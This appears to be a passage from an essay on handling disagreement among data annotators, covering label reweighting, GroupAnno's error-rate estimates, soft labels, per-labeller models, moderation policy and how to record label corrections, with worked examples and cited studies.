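The scoring method may also have contributed. Suppose 5% of the original labellers called a tweet hate speech, and the strict and lenient types differ from them by 20 points in opposite directions. The strict type's probability rises to 25%, but the lenient type's can't fall below zero, so the average for the invented population is 12.5%. The scoring formula still compares predictions with the original 5%, so a model trained on the unbalanced data, which would predict about 8.3%, scores better than one that correctly predicts the population's 12.5%. This can't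 happen with tweets on which the original labellers were fairly evenly split, and PAIR did seem to help with hate speech on those tweets too.

Real groups don't divide as neatly as the two invented types. Weighting works only if the characteristics used to set the weights are related to the labels people give, and in experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues, demographics barely helped to predict the labels new people would give. A project could therefore match its labellers to the census by age and gender and still have the wrong mixture of readings.

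### Estimating each group's errors

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) introduces GroupAnno, which treats labels as imperfect reports of one true answer, whereas PAIR treats each label as someone's view. GroupAnno estimates each labeller's sensitivity (the chance that they give a label when the item deserves it) and specificity (the chance that they withhold it when the item does not). Each rate is the sum of an overall average, an effect for each of the person's demographic groups and a personal effect.

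Nobody knows the true answers, so the method has to estimate them along with the errors:

1. It takes the share of labellers who gave an item the label as a first estimate of the probability that the label is correct.
2. It estimates the error rates that best fit these probabilities, and trains a text classifier on the same probabilities.
3. It recalculates the probability for each item from its labels, the error rates and the classifier's prediction.
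4. It repeats the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds.

The formula for the third step is:

probability = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here, p is the classifier's prediction, a is the chance of getting these labels if the item deserves the label, and b is the chance of getting them if it doesn't.

Suppose two outsiders label a post harmless and one neighbour labels it a threat. Outsiders correctly label 40% of threats and 95% of harmless posts, while neighbours correctly label 80% of threats and 90% of harmless posts. The probability of these three labels is a = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288 if the post is a threat, and b = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.090 if it is harmless. If the classifier estimates a 30% chance that the post is a threat, the final probability is about 58%, so the model labels it a threat although most annotators called it harmless.

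Liu and colleagues tested GroupAnno on comments from Wikipedia discussions. There were clear differences between groups, with native speakers of English labelling 16.9% of comments as toxic and non-native speakers only 11.8% of the same comments. These are the F1 scores of classifiers trained in three ways:

| Task | Majority vote | Errors of individuals | Errors of individuals and groups (GroupAnno) |
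|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.513 | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Personal attacks | 0.459 | 0.836 | 0.839 |
| Toxicity | 0.430 | 0.839 | 0.842 |

Nearly all of the improvement over majority voting comes from estimating individuals' errors. The groups add between 0.003 and 0.011. They may be more useful for people who have labelled only a few items, since the method can then use its estimates for their group.

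GroupAnno can also make a shared misreading worse. Suppose most labellers are outsiders who mistake signs of mourning for threats. The first step then counts those photographs as probable threats. Because the neighbours call them harmless, the neighbours appear to miss many threats, and the model may learn to discount the people who understood the photographs. In simulations, the researchers' estimates of the error rates were all within 0.06 of the true values, but each simulated item had a single true answer.

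### A reading that nobody had

Suppose ten outsiders label the hand sign and all choose "threat". Any weighting of their labels gives "threat" 100% and "loss" 0%. If neighbours are meant to count for half of the result, the weight for each is 0.5 / 0, which is undefined, because no neighbours took part. GroupAnno can't promote a dissenting label because there isn't one, and discussion among the ten could make them more confident in the same mistake.

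Only a new source of information can help, such as a better-informed labeller, the rest of the conversation or the person who posted the photograph. Adding labellers at random is an expensive way to find a better-informed one. If 5% of available workers would recognise the sign, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of a random ten would. The project would need 45 labellers for a 90% chance of including at least one who would, so asking somebody from the neighbourhood would be much cheaper.

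Recruiting annotators by demographics may not be enough, because a person can share the young man's age and race without knowing what his friends' hand signs mean. If that person also chooses "threat", giving their label a large weight makes the misreading seem to have the community's support.

### Keeping more than one label

A project that doesn't want to choose between readings can train a model on all of them. The simplest approach uses "soft labels", which are the shares of labellers who chose each option. If two out of three people call a comment sexist, the model's training target is a probability of two-thirds. A model can also predict each labeller's answer separately.

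Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, compared both with training on majority labels. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the dialect label each one. Soft labels left the macro F1 score about the same. They brought the models' predictions closer to the labellers' judgements on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither approach reliably identified which comments were contested.

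The small number of labellers may be part of the reason. If half of all Saudi speakers would call a comment sexist, three of them chosen at random will still all agree a quarter of the time. A model that correctly predicted an even split would then seem wrong.

Predicting individual labellers has had clearer success. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained people had labelled for moral values such as fairness and loyalty. A standard model given only the text predicted individual labels with a macro F1 of 62.6. The score rose to 66.8 with an adjustment for how often each person used each label, and to 72.8 when the model could also learn how each person responded to different content. More than half of the gain therefore came from differences between labellers other than how often they used each label. The comparison somewhat favours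 the new models, because a model without the labeller's identity has to give the same answer for everyone. As with labeller 72 in the earlier experiments, the model can predict these 23 people's labels only because it was trained on other labels from them.

Keeping several labels is reasonable only if they reflect more than carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) has some evidence on this from a dataset where labellers highlighted the words that led them to call a post hateful or offensive. For each pair of labellers, the researchers divided the number of words both highlighted by the number either highlighted. The average was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed.

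The researchers interpret this as a difference in thresholds, with people weighing the same evidence differently. The result is good evidence against random clicking. But two people can highlight the same word and understand it differently, just as the outsider and the neighbour would both point to the hand sign. A short note from each annotator on what the words meant would help show whether they differ in threshold or in understanding.

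### Does a policy need one answer?

A moderator has to either remove a post or leave it up, even when labellers disagree about it. There are also good reasons to treat similar posts alike, and someone whose post is removed deserves to know which rule it broke, not just that six of ten labellers found it offensive. For moderation, a written rule and a single label per post are usually better than a record of every labeller's reaction.

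Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling for *The Consensus Trap*. They argue that insisting on one truth puts consistent procedure ahead of fair outcomes and makes some people's norms look universal. They also warn that, to avoid penalties, poorly paid workers may give the answer they think the client wants. If so, some of the agreement in datasets does not reflect the workers' own judgement.

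A single score can also hide which mistakes a system makes. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, the general-purpose language model GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained on the Arabic comments scored fairly similarly on macro F1. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much material about gender, including religious advice on modest dress, while the smaller models missed implied sexism. A platform that looked only at the scores would not know whether a system would remove too much or too little.

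Sometimes, even under a clear rule, the right label depends on who wrote the text. The labellers of reclaimed slurs judged each post twice, once assuming the author belonged to the targeted group and once assuming the author didn't, and they often changed their answer. Perspective API, an automated moderation tool, saw only the text. For posts with the n-word, the average gap between its scores and the share of labellers who would report the post was 0.14 when labellers assumed the author wasn't Black, but 0.42 when they assumed the author was. A platform that relied on those scores would tend to remove posts by Black users that Black labellers would leave up.

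Some platforms let each user choose what to hide. This avoids a single standard for everyone, but it leaves people to protect themselves, and a filter that hides the n-word would also hide friendly uses of it. Filters are also unsuitable for threats, because the person threatened is no safer when other people hide the post.

A project can avoid most of this conflict by keeping the individual labels separate from any decision based on them. An outreach worker might want to see any post that two labellers in ten found threatening, while a moderator might need a clear majority before removing it. Both can work from the same ten labels, but if the dataset contains only the moderator's decision, the outreach worker can't tell that two labellers found the post threatening.

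### Recording the correction

However a project reconciles its labels, it should keep the originals and store the final labels separately. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, did this for a sample of 251 items. Three people labelled each item independently, and reviewers then settled the unresolved cases. The final labels went into a separate record, so the original disagreements remained visible. The paper also reports dropping eight items and identifies the tasks they came from. Without that information, readers of the remaining 243 labels could think the task was clearer than it was.

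Unresolved cases need a label that records why they are unresolved. The speech project mentioned above used "No consensus" if labellers couldn't agree, and "Cannot say" if they agreed that the answer depended on missing information, such as who was speaking. More context might settle a "Cannot say" case, but may not help with a "No consensus" one.

A record for the hand sign could look like this, with invented details:

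| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| First readings and labels | Eight outsiders: "mocking a dead rival", threat. Two neighbours: "grieving for a friend", loss |
| Context added, and its source | The sign honours a man who was shot last spring, according to a youth worker who knew him |
| Labels after the context | Nine choose loss and one outsider keeps threat |
| Reason for the remaining disagreement | "His rivals will still take it as a provocation" |
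| Weights and target population | None |
| Final label, and who chose it | Loss, chosen by the youth worker and a researcher |

The outsider who kept "threat" may have a good reason. This person now understands the gesture but is answering a different question, about how rivals will react. The project team could add a separate label for rivals' reactions, which they would not have thought of if they had recorded only "loss".

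If the project uses weights, it should publish the groups, the population figures behind the weights, the effective sample size and the unweighted result. It should also mark copied labels as copies. Otherwise, someone could mistake the 16 labels in the earlier example for 16 opinions, when the effective sample size is about 6.4. All the copies for one post should stay together in either the training or the test data, so that a model isn't tested on a post it was trained on.

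This much detail can identify people, especially if a group has only two members. The project may have to limit access to the group information or publish only totals, and it should tell labellers before they start who will be able to see what they write.
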